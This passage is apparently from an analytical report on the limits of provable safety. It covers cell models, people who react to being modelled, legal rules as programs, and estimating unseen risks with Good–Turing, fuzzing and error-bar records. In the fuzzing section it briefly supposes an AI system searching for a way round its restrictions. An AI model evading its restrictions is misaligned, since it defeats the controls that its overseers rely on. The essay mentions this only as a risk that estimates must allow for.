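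The scoring caused trouble here too. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, by gmdbioinformatics, describes how participants raised their scores by applying particular transformations to their data. Turbine, a company that entered a comparatively simple model, gives a more encouraging account in *How did we get a regression model to the top*. It reports that, with relevant data, predictions of some effects can match laboratory results almost as closely as repeated experiments match each other, but adds that the challenge was not difficult enough.

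The organisers made the 2026 task harder. Teams received no training set and had to predict responses in cell lines that they had seen only in an undisturbed state. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) announced six such lines, while a report on the results by the Chinese site NetEase, 网易's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), mentions three. The leading teams were:

| Place | Team | Score | Main data |
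|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Illumina, a maker of DNA sequencers | 0.4399 | Its own experiments on more than 200 cell lines |
| 2 | FlowState, two independent researchers | 0.3348 | 222 public datasets from 128 studies |
| 3 | X-team, from the drug company Xaira | 0.3263 | Its own and outside experiments, with over 37 million cells |

Of the 300 genes whose activity the organisers reduced, 298 had already appeared in experiments on two other human cell lines. The top teams started from responses measured in such experiments and adjusted them to the new cells. Even X-team, which had a large foundation model, combined the model's predictions with measured responses. The contest therefore mainly tested whether a response carries over from one kind of cell to another.

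Illumina's lead suggests that broad data helps, and Illumina (2026) credits its cell atlas for the win. But the teams also used different methods, and two people with public data beat several better-equipped competitors. Small differences in score mean little, because the way a team turned a predicted average into individual cells could change its score by 0.004, about twice the gap between third and fourth place.

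In *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (December 2026), Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues at Google DeepMind and its partners reported a clearer advance over simple averages. They trained a language model on 564 million cells and had it predict how each response differs from the average response. Across 32 held-out settings, the model recovered 49 percent of what they count as the achievable signal, compared with 33 percent for the average response alone and 31 percent for the best earlier model of similar breadth.

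They also used CellGemma to screen 15,000 compounds for ones that might make thyroid cancer cells easier for engineered immune cells to attack. Some of the compounds worked in the laboratory, although they were in neither the training nor the test data. This is a success for drug discovery, because a few good candidates can justify a whole screen. But proving that no compound on a list is harmful would require the model to be right about every compound, and even the successful ones had different effects in different cell lines.

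### Missing parts, unmeasured rates and context

Unmeasured rates are the easiest of the three obstacles to address. Better measurements narrow the range of possible values, and more computing lets modellers try more combinations, as Maytin and colleagues did with 27 settings for the SMC complexes. Until then, modellers can use a credal set to include the remaining uncertainty in their conclusions.

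However, using a set of possible rates does not help when the model is missing a reaction. Suppose a cell makes 5 molecules of a toxin a second and breaks down a fraction k of its stock each second, where k is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.2. The stock settles where production and breakdown balance, at 5/k, so the model predicts between 25 and 50 molecules. Suppose an unidentified protein also brings in 3 molecules a second from outside. The stock then settles at 8/k, which is 80 if k is 0.1. Every member of the credal set gives that outcome a probability of zero, because every member leaves out the same reaction.

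Widening the range for k can hide the mistake. With k at 0.0625, the model gives 80 molecules, which matches the measurement. But if a drug then stops the cell from making the toxin, the adjusted model predicts that the number of molecules will fall to zero, while in the real cell it falls only to 30. The unrealistic SMC values that best fitted the map of DNA contacts may be hiding a mistake in the same way.

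A modeller can do better by adding an unexplained inflow of between 0 and 4 molecules a second. The predicted range becomes 25 to 90, which includes the true value, and the modeller doesn't need to know which protein is responsible. Biologists have found such a flow in the minimal cell, which takes up building blocks of DNA and RNA through an unidentified transporter. The modeller still needs evidence for the limit of 4, perhaps from measuring how fast the toxin disappears from the surrounding medium. The modeller also has to suspect an extra inflow, but the unknown protein might instead damage the enzyme that breaks down the toxin.

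More computing alone cannot reveal what a missing part does, though it can help researchers decide where to look, as the predicted protein shapes did for Mushegian and colleagues. More data helps if it comes from experiments that change that part. Another thousand measurements of undisturbed cells would mostly make the rate estimates more precise.

A cell's response can still depend on context even when every part has a name and every rate has been measured in one setting. Broader data should reduce this problem, and Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) announced commitments of $1.8 billion to data and tools for predicting how cells respond. But nobody can test every context. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make about 200 million pairs, and each pair could behave differently in each type of cell. For untested contexts, modelers have to assume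 that the response is the same or set a limit on how much it can differ.

### Blind predictions for untested changes

The minimal cell syn3A would be well suited to testing how much the unknown parts matter. Modellers would freeze their model, and an independent laboratory would choose changes that nobody had tried. These would need to involve more than one gene, because biologists have already disrupted syn3A's genes one by one. The laboratory could reduce the expression of both genes in 1,000 random pairs, out of the roughly 102,000 pairs that syn3A's 452 protein-coding genes make, and grow some of the cells in an unfamiliar medium. The modellers would state a range for each pair's growth rate in advance and claim that at most 1 percent of the results would fall outside these ranges.

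About ten misses would be consistent with that claim, and thirty would refute it. The laboratory would also have to report how wide the ranges were, since a range from death to normal growth would contain almost any result. It would then have to compare its ranges with those from a simple rule, such as adding the two single effects.

The pattern of misses would show which obstacle matters most. If they were concentrated in pairs that include a gene of unknown function, the main obstacle would be the unknown parts, and a proof about the cell would have to wait until biologists understood those parts or could limit their effects. If the misses disappeared once researchers measured the relevant rates, that would suggest the difficulty is mostly labour. If they appeared mainly in the unfamiliar medium, engineers could trust the model only in conditions like those already tested. And if narrow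 ranges held even for genes of unknown function, a cell model could support a useful proof without being complete.

The Virtual Cell Challenge has hidden results and hundreds of teams, so its organisers could run a version for human cells by asking for a range with each prediction and counting how many results fall outside the ranges. Maytin and colleagues have also published predictions that an experimenter could check now. They simulated which stretches of syn3A's DNA touch at each stage of the life cycle, and propose comparing the simulated contacts with measurements from cells that all start the cycle together.

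## Whether people change when they are modelled: evidence from institutions

People, unlike cells or prime numbers, can read a model, or notice how an institution treats them because of it, and then behave differently. A model of a bank or a benefit system could therefore be accurate until someone starts using it. If that is common, more labour and data won't be enough, because all the data will come from before the model was used. A limit on the chance that the model is wrong would have the same weakness if engineers had estimated it from past records. But people's reactions may be one more interaction for modellers to include, just as engineers added electric motors to their model after the 1996 blackout.

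### An inflation target that stops working

The economist Robert Lucas made the best-known version of this argument in 1976. Governments were using equations fitted to past data to choose policies, and Lucas pointed out that the data reflected how people had behaved under past policies. A new policy gives people reasons to behave differently, so the equations may fail when a government relies on them to choose one.

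Suppose that inflation has varied a little around 2 percent for decades, that everyone expects 2 percent, and that in percentage terms

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

Unexpected inflation lowers unemployment here because firms mistake a general rise in prices for stronger demand for their own products, and hire more people. An economist who overlooks expectations fits a line to the records and gets unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation, which matches every year. The line implies that the government can cut unemployment to 4 percent by holding inflation at 6 percent. This works at first. Then people come to expect 6 percent, so none of the inflation is unexpected, and unemployment returns to 6 percent with inflation three times as high as before.

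The economist could have proved from the fitted line that the policy would keep unemployment at 4 percent, and no test against the old records would have exposed the mistake. Adding expectations to the model corrects this structural error. Lucas wanted economists to build models from things that a policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology. His critique therefore rules out only some models of people. But the economist still has to find out how people form expectations, and a new policy might change that too.

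### Diagnoses that change patients

The philosopher Ian Hacking described "looping effects", in which classifying people changes them, and the changes alter the classification. Hacking's main example was multiple personality, which doctors rarely diagnosed before the 1970s. In *Making Up People* (2006), Hacking writes that the first patients had two or three personalities each, and that within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists then revised their description of the disorder to match. Psychiatrists disagree about how much of the rise in diagnoses came from the label and how much from doctors recognising cases they had missed.

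In the inflation example, people's behaviour changed but the word "unemployment" kept its meaning. In a looping effect, the meaning of the category changes too. A safety specification that limits harm to people with a certain diagnosis might cover quite different people ten years later, even if nobody has edited it.

### Retraining on the consequences

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical account of predictions that influence what they predict. In its example, a bank charges a higher interest rate to an applicant it thinks is likely to default, and the higher rate makes default more likely. When predictions change outcomes in this way, institutions usually respond by retraining their models on newer data.

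Let θ be a model's settings, and D(θ) the distribution of people and outcomes that results when an institution acts on that model. A model θ* is performatively stable if it has the lowest average error on D(θ*), the data its own use produces. Retraining a stable model on that data returns the same model.

The following numerical example is adapted from a coin-flipping example in the paper. A bank sorts applicants into two groups of equal size. If it treated everyone as a 50 percent risk, 60 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second would default. Each percentage point of predicted risk above 50 raises the interest rate enough to add 0.2 points to the actual risk, and each point below 50 lowers the rate enough to subtract 0.2 points. The bank's model first predicts 50 percent for the first group, and 60 percent default. After retraining, it predicts 60 percent, and 62 percent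 default. The next two predictions are 62 and 62.4 percent, and the sequence settles at 62.5. At that point the prediction matches the first group's default rate exactly, partly because the higher interest rate has caused some of the defaults.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always converges to a single stable point under three conditions:

- The error measure is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards like a bowl, with a curvature of at least γ.
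- It is also smooth, so that its slope changes by at most β times any change in the model or the data.
- People do not react too strongly. If the model's settings change by some amount, the distribution moves by at most s times that amount, and s is less than γ/β. (The paper writes ε for s.)

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most sβ/γ, which is below 1. For the bank, the factor is 0.2. The Lipschitz test for models of grids worked the same way. Both tests depend on a number that has to come from observation, which here is how strongly people react.

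If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose that drivers avoid a road whenever an app puts the chance of a jam at one half or more, and otherwise crowd onto it. When the app forecasts a jam, the road stays clear, so the retrained app forecasts a clear road, and the road jams. The forecasts alternate for ever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves more generally that any algorithm that learns as it goes converges to performative stability if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. No single forecast is stable in the traffic example, so the result can only apply there to a mixture of forecasts.

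A stable model can still be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the usual methods converge to the model with the highest average error on the data it produces. Stability also concerns only accuracy, and the bank's stable model was accurate while it pushed people into default. The theory also assumes that people react to a given model the same way every time, but patients who have read about a diagnosis, or depositors who remember the last bank failure, may react differently.

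### Predicting people who never see the prediction

Even when nobody acts on the predictions, models of individual lives have not been very accurate. In the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families when a child was 15, such as the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for whether the child's main carer had been laid off (*The Benchmarking Epistemology*, 2025). A simple model with four variables did only slightly worse than the winners,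 and the teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

*Machine Learning Models … Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) addresses the concern that the six outcomes were an unlucky choice. It reports results for 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median score was 0.03, and the median gain over a model with a single variable was 0.01. Height was among the most predictable outcomes, but a model that used only a child's sex and height at age nine did nearly as well as the best model. Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and leave open how newer ones would perform.

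*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Dutch contest that offered better conditions. It asked 147 researchers to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Scores combined the share of new parents a model identified with the share of its predicted parents who had a child, and a perfect score was 1. With survey data, the best model scored 0.76 and missed a third of the new parents. A model that used only people's stated intention to have children scored 0.64. With government records on about six million people, the best score was 0.59, and training on more than about 100,000 of them hardly helped.

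Sivak and colleagues also simulated how chance affects conception, pregnancy and contraceptive failure. They estimated that even a perfect model of the survey group would score only 0.86 to 0.94. Missing data, weak methods or other kinds of chance must explain some of the gap between that limit and the scores models achieved.

None of the families saw the predictions, so these low scores are not evidence that people change when they are modelled. The scores do make proofs about particular individuals look unpromising. A proof about a large group could still succeed, since a hospital planning its maternity wards needs only the number of births, not the parents' names. But a group's numbers can shift when an institution changes its policy, so the more relevant evidence concerns predictions of how people respond to interventions.

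### Language models as stand-ins for people

The best results of this kind come from *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), by a team led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar. The team had GPT-4 simulate how samples of Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the 469 measured ones, even for studies that were unpublished when the model's training data ended. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, put the correlation at 0.85, as good as or better than human forecasters. But the model consistently overestimated effect sizes, and it did less well on a second collection of 15 very large studies.

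Later work supports the same conclusion. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues report that training a model on individual responses from 210 past experiments improved its predictions for studies it had not seen. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) had language models forecast the effects of economic programmes from researchers' published plans. The forecasts had small errors across a range of settings when compared with results released after the models' cut-off dates.

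Simulating particular people is harder. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built "digital twins" by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then asked the twins and the real people new questions in 19 studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was 0.20. On an accuracy scale where random answers scored 0.629, the twins scored 0.748, while simulated people based on 14 demographic facts scored 0.746. The twins also varied less and were more rational than the real people. An earlier study reported that twins based on two-hour interviews matched people's survey answers 85 percent as well as the people matched their own earlier answers. Peng and colleagues object that its data are not public and that its validation questions may have overlapped with the interviews.

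*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) used field trials in which official records showed who got a COVID-19 vaccine. In the Swedish trial, a 200-kronor payment raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants whose results the researchers held back. The forecasts varied widely.

| Forecast | Estimated effect of the payment, in percentage points |
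|---|---|
| Four open models trained on related trials and surveys | 45, 20, 8 and −5 |
| The same models trained on a pilot sample from the trial | 1.6 to 2.8 |
| The pilot sample by itself, with no model | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o, without extra training | 4.2 |

Models trained on the pilot reproduced vaccination rates well, but mostly by copying the pilot's results, including its random errors. GPT-4o came close, but it was trained after the trial was published, so its training data may have included the results. Across both trials, predicting no effect from the interventions did about as well as the pilot-trained models. The trials were too small to show whether the models had learned anything about the effects.

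Models that correlate well with results across many experiments can therefore still be unreliable about a particular one, which is usually what a safety proof concerns. GPT-4o and these open models are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which might do better. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) raises a more lasting concern. It reports that simulated people are more reliable when they respond directly to rewards than when they have to interpret what others are signalling, as depositors must when deciding whether to join a bank run. None of these studies tested how people react to the use of a model. Researchers could test this by having an institution use a model in some randomly chosen towns and not in others, and checking whether it stays equally accurate in both.

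### Statutes as programs

Institutions also consist of written rules, which are much easier to formalise than people. In 1986, Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues published *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, which translated a large part of the 1981 Act into rules that a computer could apply. Roughly stated, one rule is that a person is a British citizen if they were born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect, to a parent who was then a British citizen or settled in the country. Given the facts of a case, the program could work out whether someone was a citizen and list the rules it had used.

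Such rules are close to mathematical definitions because Parliament creates the status of citizen by stipulating who has it. A programmer can check the formal rule against the text of the Act without measuring anything. But new evidence can overturn a conclusion reached under the Act, whereas adding a premise never invalidates a mathematical proof. For example, the Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the country as having a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown".

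In 2021, Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko presented Catala, a programming language with built-in support for general rules and exceptions. In American tax law, for example, people who sell their main home can usually exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their income, but the limit is $500,000 for many couples who file jointly. Merigoux and his colleagues used Catala to formalise this provision and France's complicated family benefits, and found a bug in the official benefits software. They also proved that the main steps of Catala's translation into ordinary code are correct. For an institution's written rules, the view that the difficulty is mostly labour looks right.

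Other legal terms are open-textured, meaning that nobody has settled in advance everything they cover. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule against vehicles in a park, which clearly covers cars but may or may not cover bicycles. Under the Nationality Act, a person who applies for naturalisation must be "of good character". A program can take an official's verdict on this as an input, and a proof can then show that nobody is naturalised without a favourable one. But the proof doesn't cover how officials reach their verdicts, whether two of them would agree, or whether their standards will drift. Legislators often choose such words because they can't foresee every case.

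Even a precise rule doesn't determine how people will respond to it. Suppose a benefit of $2,000 a year stops at an income of $30,000. Someone who earns $30,500 would be better off working slightly less. If people did this, a Catala program would still calculate every household's payment correctly, but a budget based on last year's incomes would be too low.

### Letting people do anything on a list

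Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to understand, and remark that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest a nondeterministic world model instead, which would list the ways each person might behave. The proof would have to hold for every combination of those behaviours.

A proof that covers every possible reaction is the best answer to the problem of people who change when someone models them, because it holds whichever reaction occurs. Suppose an autonomous car follows another vehicle, both at 20 metres per second. The driver in front may brake at up to 8 metres per second squared, which is about what tyres and road allow. The autonomous car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the front vehicle stops after 25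 metres and the autonomous car after 43.3, so a gap of 18.3 metres is enough. This holds even if the driver in front has read the proof and brakes to try to cause a crash. The tank proof treated the inflow in the same way.

Both guarantees still hold because physical equipment limits what people can do. But if a third driver may pull in 5 metres ahead of the autonomous car and brake hard, the guarantee can no longer be proved, because a crash is possible. The developers could remove this manoeuvre from the list, but then they would again be relying on a prediction of how people behave. They could instead weaken the specification to say that the car never causes a crash. They may be able to prove that, but the theorem would not limit the number of crashes, which could increase if drivers started cutting in more often.

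Some guarantees become trivial when a model allows for every action people could take. Suppose a bank's 1,000 customers have each deposited $100, and the bank keeps $10,000 in cash and lends out the rest. If customers may withdraw any amount up to their balance, nobody can prove that the bank will be able to pay them all today. The bank could guarantee this by keeping the full $100,000 in its vault, but then it couldn't lend any of it. An AI system that gives medical advice has a similar problem. If patients may do anything after reading the advice, the only system that provably never contributes to harm is one that gives no advice.

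The bank could try to shorten the list using its records, which might show that no more than 5 percent of customers have ever withdrawn their money on the same day. It would need only $5,000 to pay them. But customers who hear that others are withdrawing have a reason to do the same, so records from quiet years are weak evidence of what would happen in a panic. A set of probabilities based on the same records would be no safer. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the rigour engineers can apply to sensors is not available for social phenomena, and suggest using stronger models for the machinery than for the people around it.

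A rule that machines enforce works better. If the bank's systems pay out at most $10 a day from each account, then 1,000 accounts can't take more than $10,000 today, however frightened their owners are. But the proof assumes that the number of accounts won't grow. Customers who dislike the limit could each spread their $100 over ten accounts, and then the bank could again lose all its cash in a morning. The model's author had listed every amount a customer might withdraw, but had not thought of customers opening new accounts.

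## Whether possibilities nobody has listed can be bounded

A wider set of probabilities would not have protected the bank. All members of a credal set, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, assign probabilities over the same list of ways the world could be. They may give completely different probabilities for how many customers will withdraw their money, but none assigns any probability to customers opening new accounts, just as no member of the set for the cell's toxin assigned any to the missing reaction.

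The limit ε on the chance that a model is wrong is supposed to cover such omissions, but it can do so only if someone can justify a number for possibilities nobody has thought of.

### Adding "something else" to the list

An obvious way to complete a list of hypotheses is to add "something else", which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis. Two statisticians, Leonard Savage and George Barnard, argued about it in a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted in *G.A. Barnard* (2017). Savage said that a catch-all can complete any list, and that its probability is usually very small. Barnard asked how likely a penny is to land heads if "something else" is true. Nobody knows, but Bayes's rule needs that number, called a likelihood, to work out how evidence changes the probability of each hypothesis. When Dennis Lindley suggested giving the unlisted hypotheses a probability of ε, a letter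 that usually stands for a small number, Barnard replied that ε could be anything up to 1.

In an example from Wenmackers and Romeijn's *New Theory about Old Evidence* (2016), a food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for *Salmonella*. The inspector assumes that a careful kitchen infects 1 percent of its dishes and a careless one 20 percent, and at first thinks both kinds of kitchen equally likely. All five tests are positive. The chance of this is one in 10 billion for a careful kitchen and about 3 in 10,000 for a careless one, so the inspector should be more than 99.9999 percent sure that the kitchen is careless. Then the inspector realises that the test strips may have been contaminated, which would make every result positive. If this explanation had been on the list from the start with a probability of 1 percent, its probability after the tests would be about 98 percent.

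Suppose the inspector had instead given 1 percent to "something else" and allowed its likelihood to be anything from 0 to 1. After the five tests, the probability of a careless kitchen would lie between 1.6 percent and almost 100 percent. This credal set allows for the contaminated strips, but the inspector can learn almost nothing about the kitchen from it. The inspector can still conclude that a careless kitchen is over three million times as likely as a careful one, because the unknown likelihood cancels out of that ratio.

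Wenmackers and Romeijn describe the catch-all with a set of probabilities for this reason. They agree with the philosopher Abner Shimony, who advised in 1970 against giving the catch-all a numerical probability. In one version of their theory, the inspector keeps the unknown numbers as symbols throughout the calculation. In the other, every probability the inspector states is conditional on the truth being on the list, much like the conclusion of a safety proof.

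Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, doubt that the catch-all has a clear meaning. To know what "everything else" contains, a person would have to subtract the listed possibilities from a complete range, and someone who is unaware of some possibilities has no such range. They do accept a more modest entry for whatever a person suspects they have left out.

These objections weaken learning from evidence more than they weaken a safety bound. The ε bound needs no likelihood, because it assumes that harm is certain if the model is wrong. The catch-all also has a clear meaning when it means only that a single assumption is false, such as the tank proof's minimum drain rate. But Barnard's remark about ε still applies, because an engineer needs a source for its value.

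### When the list grows

During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out. Mosquitoes bred in the bowls and spread yellow fever. Karni and Vierø (2010) use this case in *Reverse Bayesianism* to illustrate what economists call growing awareness, the discovery of a possibility, or of a link between an action and its result, that people had not considered.

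Karni and Vierø's rule for newly discovered possibilities keeps the old probabilities in proportion. Suppose a water company blames 60 percent of overflows on heavy rain and 40 percent on stuck inlet valves. Then someone thinks of leaves, and the company decides that leaves cause 20 percent. The rule cuts rain to 48 percent and valves to 32 percent, which keeps their ratio at three to two. They call this reverse Bayesianism because ruling out leaves by the ordinary Bayesian rule would restore the original 60 and 40.

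The rule does not supply the 20 percent. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) quotes Karni and Vierø as saying that "our theory does not predict the probability of the new events". Karni and Vierø (2014) later extended the theory to people who expect to discover consequences they cannot yet imagine. They infer a person's probability of such a discovery from his or her choices, so it measures how open-minded the person is, which may have little to do with how much is missing from the list.

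Steele and Stefánsson argue that even the fixed proportions can be wrong, because a new possibility may be evidence about the old ones. Nineteenth-century physicists had opinions on whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion, and Einstein's proposal of special relativity gave them good reason to change the relative probabilities of the two answers. Likewise, a water company might think an overflow equally likely in spring and autumn until somebody mentions that fallen leaves can cause one. Steele and Stefánsson allow that the rule may hold in Karni and Vierø's own framework, where the old possibilities are so specific that a new one can't overlap with them, but engineers rarely have a list that detailed.

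Adding hypotheses as they occur to people has another problem. De Heide (2021), in *Bayesian learning*, shows that a learner who follows Wenmackers and Romeijn's rules may never settle on the truth, even after the true hypothesis joins the list. This can happen when there is an endless supply of new hypotheses tailored to fit the data so far. De Heide's fix limits the initial probability of each new hypothesis and doesn't count earlier evidence in its favour. The food inspector then could not count the five positive tests in favour of contaminated strips, and would have to run a new test, perhaps by dipping a strip in clean water. This restriction seems useful for an engineer who explains each accident with a new theory.

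### Kinds of incident seen only once

None of these theories says how large ε should be, but counting can help. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method while trying to break the German Enigma cipher, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). If someone has made n observations, and Φ₁ kinds of thing appeared exactly once among them, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is

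Φ₁/n.

Suppose a water company has 1,000 incident reports, and 20 kinds of incident appear only once. The company can estimate the chance that the next report describes a new kind of incident as 20/1,000, or 2 percent, without naming the kinds it hasn't seen. This is because, if it shuffles the reports, the last one describes a kind missing from the other 999 only if that kind appears once in the whole pile, which is true of 20 reports in 1,000.

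A related formula predicts how many new kinds will turn up in further reports. If the company collects t times as many reports as it already has, and Φ₂ kinds have appeared twice, Φ₃ three times and so on, the expected number is

tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − …

For another 100 reports, t is 0.1. If 15 kinds have appeared twice, the first two terms give 2 − 0.15 = 1.85 new kinds. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, warn that the formula can become unstable when t is above 1, so the company shouldn't use it to predict how many new kinds will appear in a future batch larger than the set of reports it already has.

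They also warn that estimates from small samples can be unreliable. In their example, a language model answers the same question 15 times and gives six different answers, three of them only once. The estimated chance of a new answer is 3/15, or 20 percent, close to the assumed true chance of 21 percent. If one of those three answers had instead been a repeat of the most common answer, the estimate would have been 2/15, or 13 percent. Their correction pulls unreliable estimates towards 50 percent, and moves this one to 20.4 percent.

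Even 1,000 reports leave a wide margin in the worst case. A theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) limits how far the total probability of everything unseen is likely to rise above its average across samples. For n independent observations, the chance that it exceeds that average by d or more is at most e^(−nd²). With 1,000 reports, this bound falls to 5 percent only when d is about 5.5 percentage points. For a d of one in a million, the company would need about 3 trillion reports. The margin can be much smaller in particular cases, but somebody has to justify the extra assumptions. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that, without such assumptions, no estimator of the unseen probability is reliable for every distribution. For example, the estimate is zero if every kind of incident in the company's files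 appears at least twice, yet an incident that causes one report in 10,000 has a 90 percent chance of being absent from the first 1,000.

The estimate also depends on how the company sorts its reports. If it sorts them by exact circumstances, every report may be the only one of its kind, which would make the estimate 100 percent. The 2 percent covers both trivial and catastrophic surprises, so it only very loosely limits the chance that the next report describes a new catastrophe.

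### When somebody is looking for gaps

The shuffling argument works only if the next report comes from the same conditions as the old ones. A new factory upstream would break this assumption, and so would someone who searches for weaknesses.

Software testers have measured the effect of such a search. In fuzzing, a tool feeds a program huge numbers of partly random inputs to see whether any makes it fail. Simple tools choose inputs in the same way throughout, so testers can use Good–Turing to estimate the chance that the next input will reach new code, which is an upper limit on the chance that it will reveal a new bug. Adaptive tools keep the inputs that reached new code and vary them, so their chance of finding a particular bug rises as they run. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimators then substantially understate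 the risk. An engineer who relied on them might stop testing when the tool needed to run for orders of magnitude longer. Böhme and colleagues devised estimators that allow for this kind of search, but they apply to a tool whose method the engineer knows. A human attacker, or an AI system looking for a way round its restrictions, may change methods without warning.

The estimate can also be too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which one test enters part of a program for the first time and reaches about 1,000 new pieces of code. The Good–Turing estimate jumps from 0.04 to about 10, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that reached at least one piece of code that no other test reached. In the example, 3 of the 100 tests did, so their estimate is 3 percent. On real programs, their method's typical error was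 a fifth of Good–Turing's. A water company could likewise count a storm that causes a dozen new kinds of damage as one surprise.

### Error bars and later measurements

Scientific error bars offer another way to judge how often experts overlook something. A physicist who reports a value with a margin of error is claiming that no unnoticed effect has shifted the result by much more than that margin. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared historical values of physical constants with later, more accurate ones, and found that scientists had consistently understated their errors. In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a speed of light of 299,776 kilometres a second, give or take 4. The true value is 299,792, so his error was four times the margin he gave.

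David Bailey's *Not Normal* (2017) is much broader, covering 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields. If errors followed the usual bell curve, two results would disagree by more than five standard deviations about once in 1.7 million comparisons. Bailey found such disagreements up to 100,000 times as often, which would be about once in 17 comparisons.

Some of these surprises must have come from sources of error that the scientists knew about but misjudged, so the figures don't measure only omissions. But Bailey found that the size of the disagreements follows a fairly regular pattern, and concluded that errors from mistakes and unknown problems are not completely unpredictable. This is the best evidence that people can bound possibilities they haven't listed. An engineer can look up how often similar claims have failed, and by how much, and widen the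 margin without knowing what will go wrong. Judging by the same record, the engineer's first guess at ε will probably be much too small.

### Bugs around verified software

There is less evidence from verified software, but it is more direct. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three systems with formal proofs, each running on several computers that coordinate by sending messages. Through testing and code review, the team found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. Eleven were in the ordinary code that connects the verified part to the operating system and network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The team found none in the verified protocols, although unverified systems often have protocol bugs.

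The proofs worked where they applied, and the failures clustered at the boundary of what they covered. Testers searching for unlisted possibilities therefore know to concentrate on the connecting code. These findings don't give a failure rate, because the team searched for bugs and did not count how often they occurred in normal use.

A Wi-Fi flaw published the same year shows how an omission can affect almost everyone. Researchers had proved that the procedure for joining a protected network keeps the encryption key secret. Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found that an attacker could make a device install the same key twice, which reset its counters and exposed some of its traffic. The key stayed secret, as proved, but the proof's model did not include when a device installs the key, so the proof could not rule out a second installation.

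### Letting a component do anything at all

One response to these failures is to describe only effects instead of listing causes, as the tank proof did with its inflow. If the proof assumes only that a pump delivers some flow up to its physical maximum, it also covers pump faults that nobody has ever seen. If the proof needs the pump to work, an engineer can count how often pumps of that type fail for any reason and use this rate as part of ε.

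This works only for effects that the model includes. A model that represents only the flow a pump delivers doesn't cover the pump catching fire and melting the tank wall. Steele and Stefánsson give a similar example from conservation, in which an official considers releasing a moth to control prickly pear, an invasive cactus. The official lists two possibilities, that the moth will eat the cactus and that it won't. This list is logically complete, but it leaves out the chance that the moth will eat native plants. In Australia in the 1920s, the moth destroyed the cactus as planned, but other imported species had worse results.

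Adding effects to cover such cases can make the proof impossible, as it did for the bank whose customers could withdraw any amount.

### Making the world smaller

Engineers can instead change the surroundings so that fewer things can happen. A roof keeps rain out of the tank, a grating keeps leaves out of the drain, and a locked door keeps out people with hoses. These barriers make the proof's assumptions more likely to be true and past records a better guide. Conditions vary less inside a sealed room than outside, so Good–Turing is more likely to work there.

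Barriers limit what the system can do, since a car that is safe only on a fenced track can't take anyone to work. They also have unlisted effects of their own. The bowls of water in Panama stopped the ants, but mosquitoes bred in them.

### Alarms for the unfamiliar

The last reply is to detect a new situation when it arises and then switch to a safe mode, as a run-time monitor does. A novelty detector learns the pattern of ordinary readings and raises an alarm when a new reading differs too much from it. Suppose it scores each hour for strangeness and raises an alarm only if the score is higher than in every one of 1,000 recorded ordinary hours. If the next hour is also ordinary and conditions have not changed, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 1,001.

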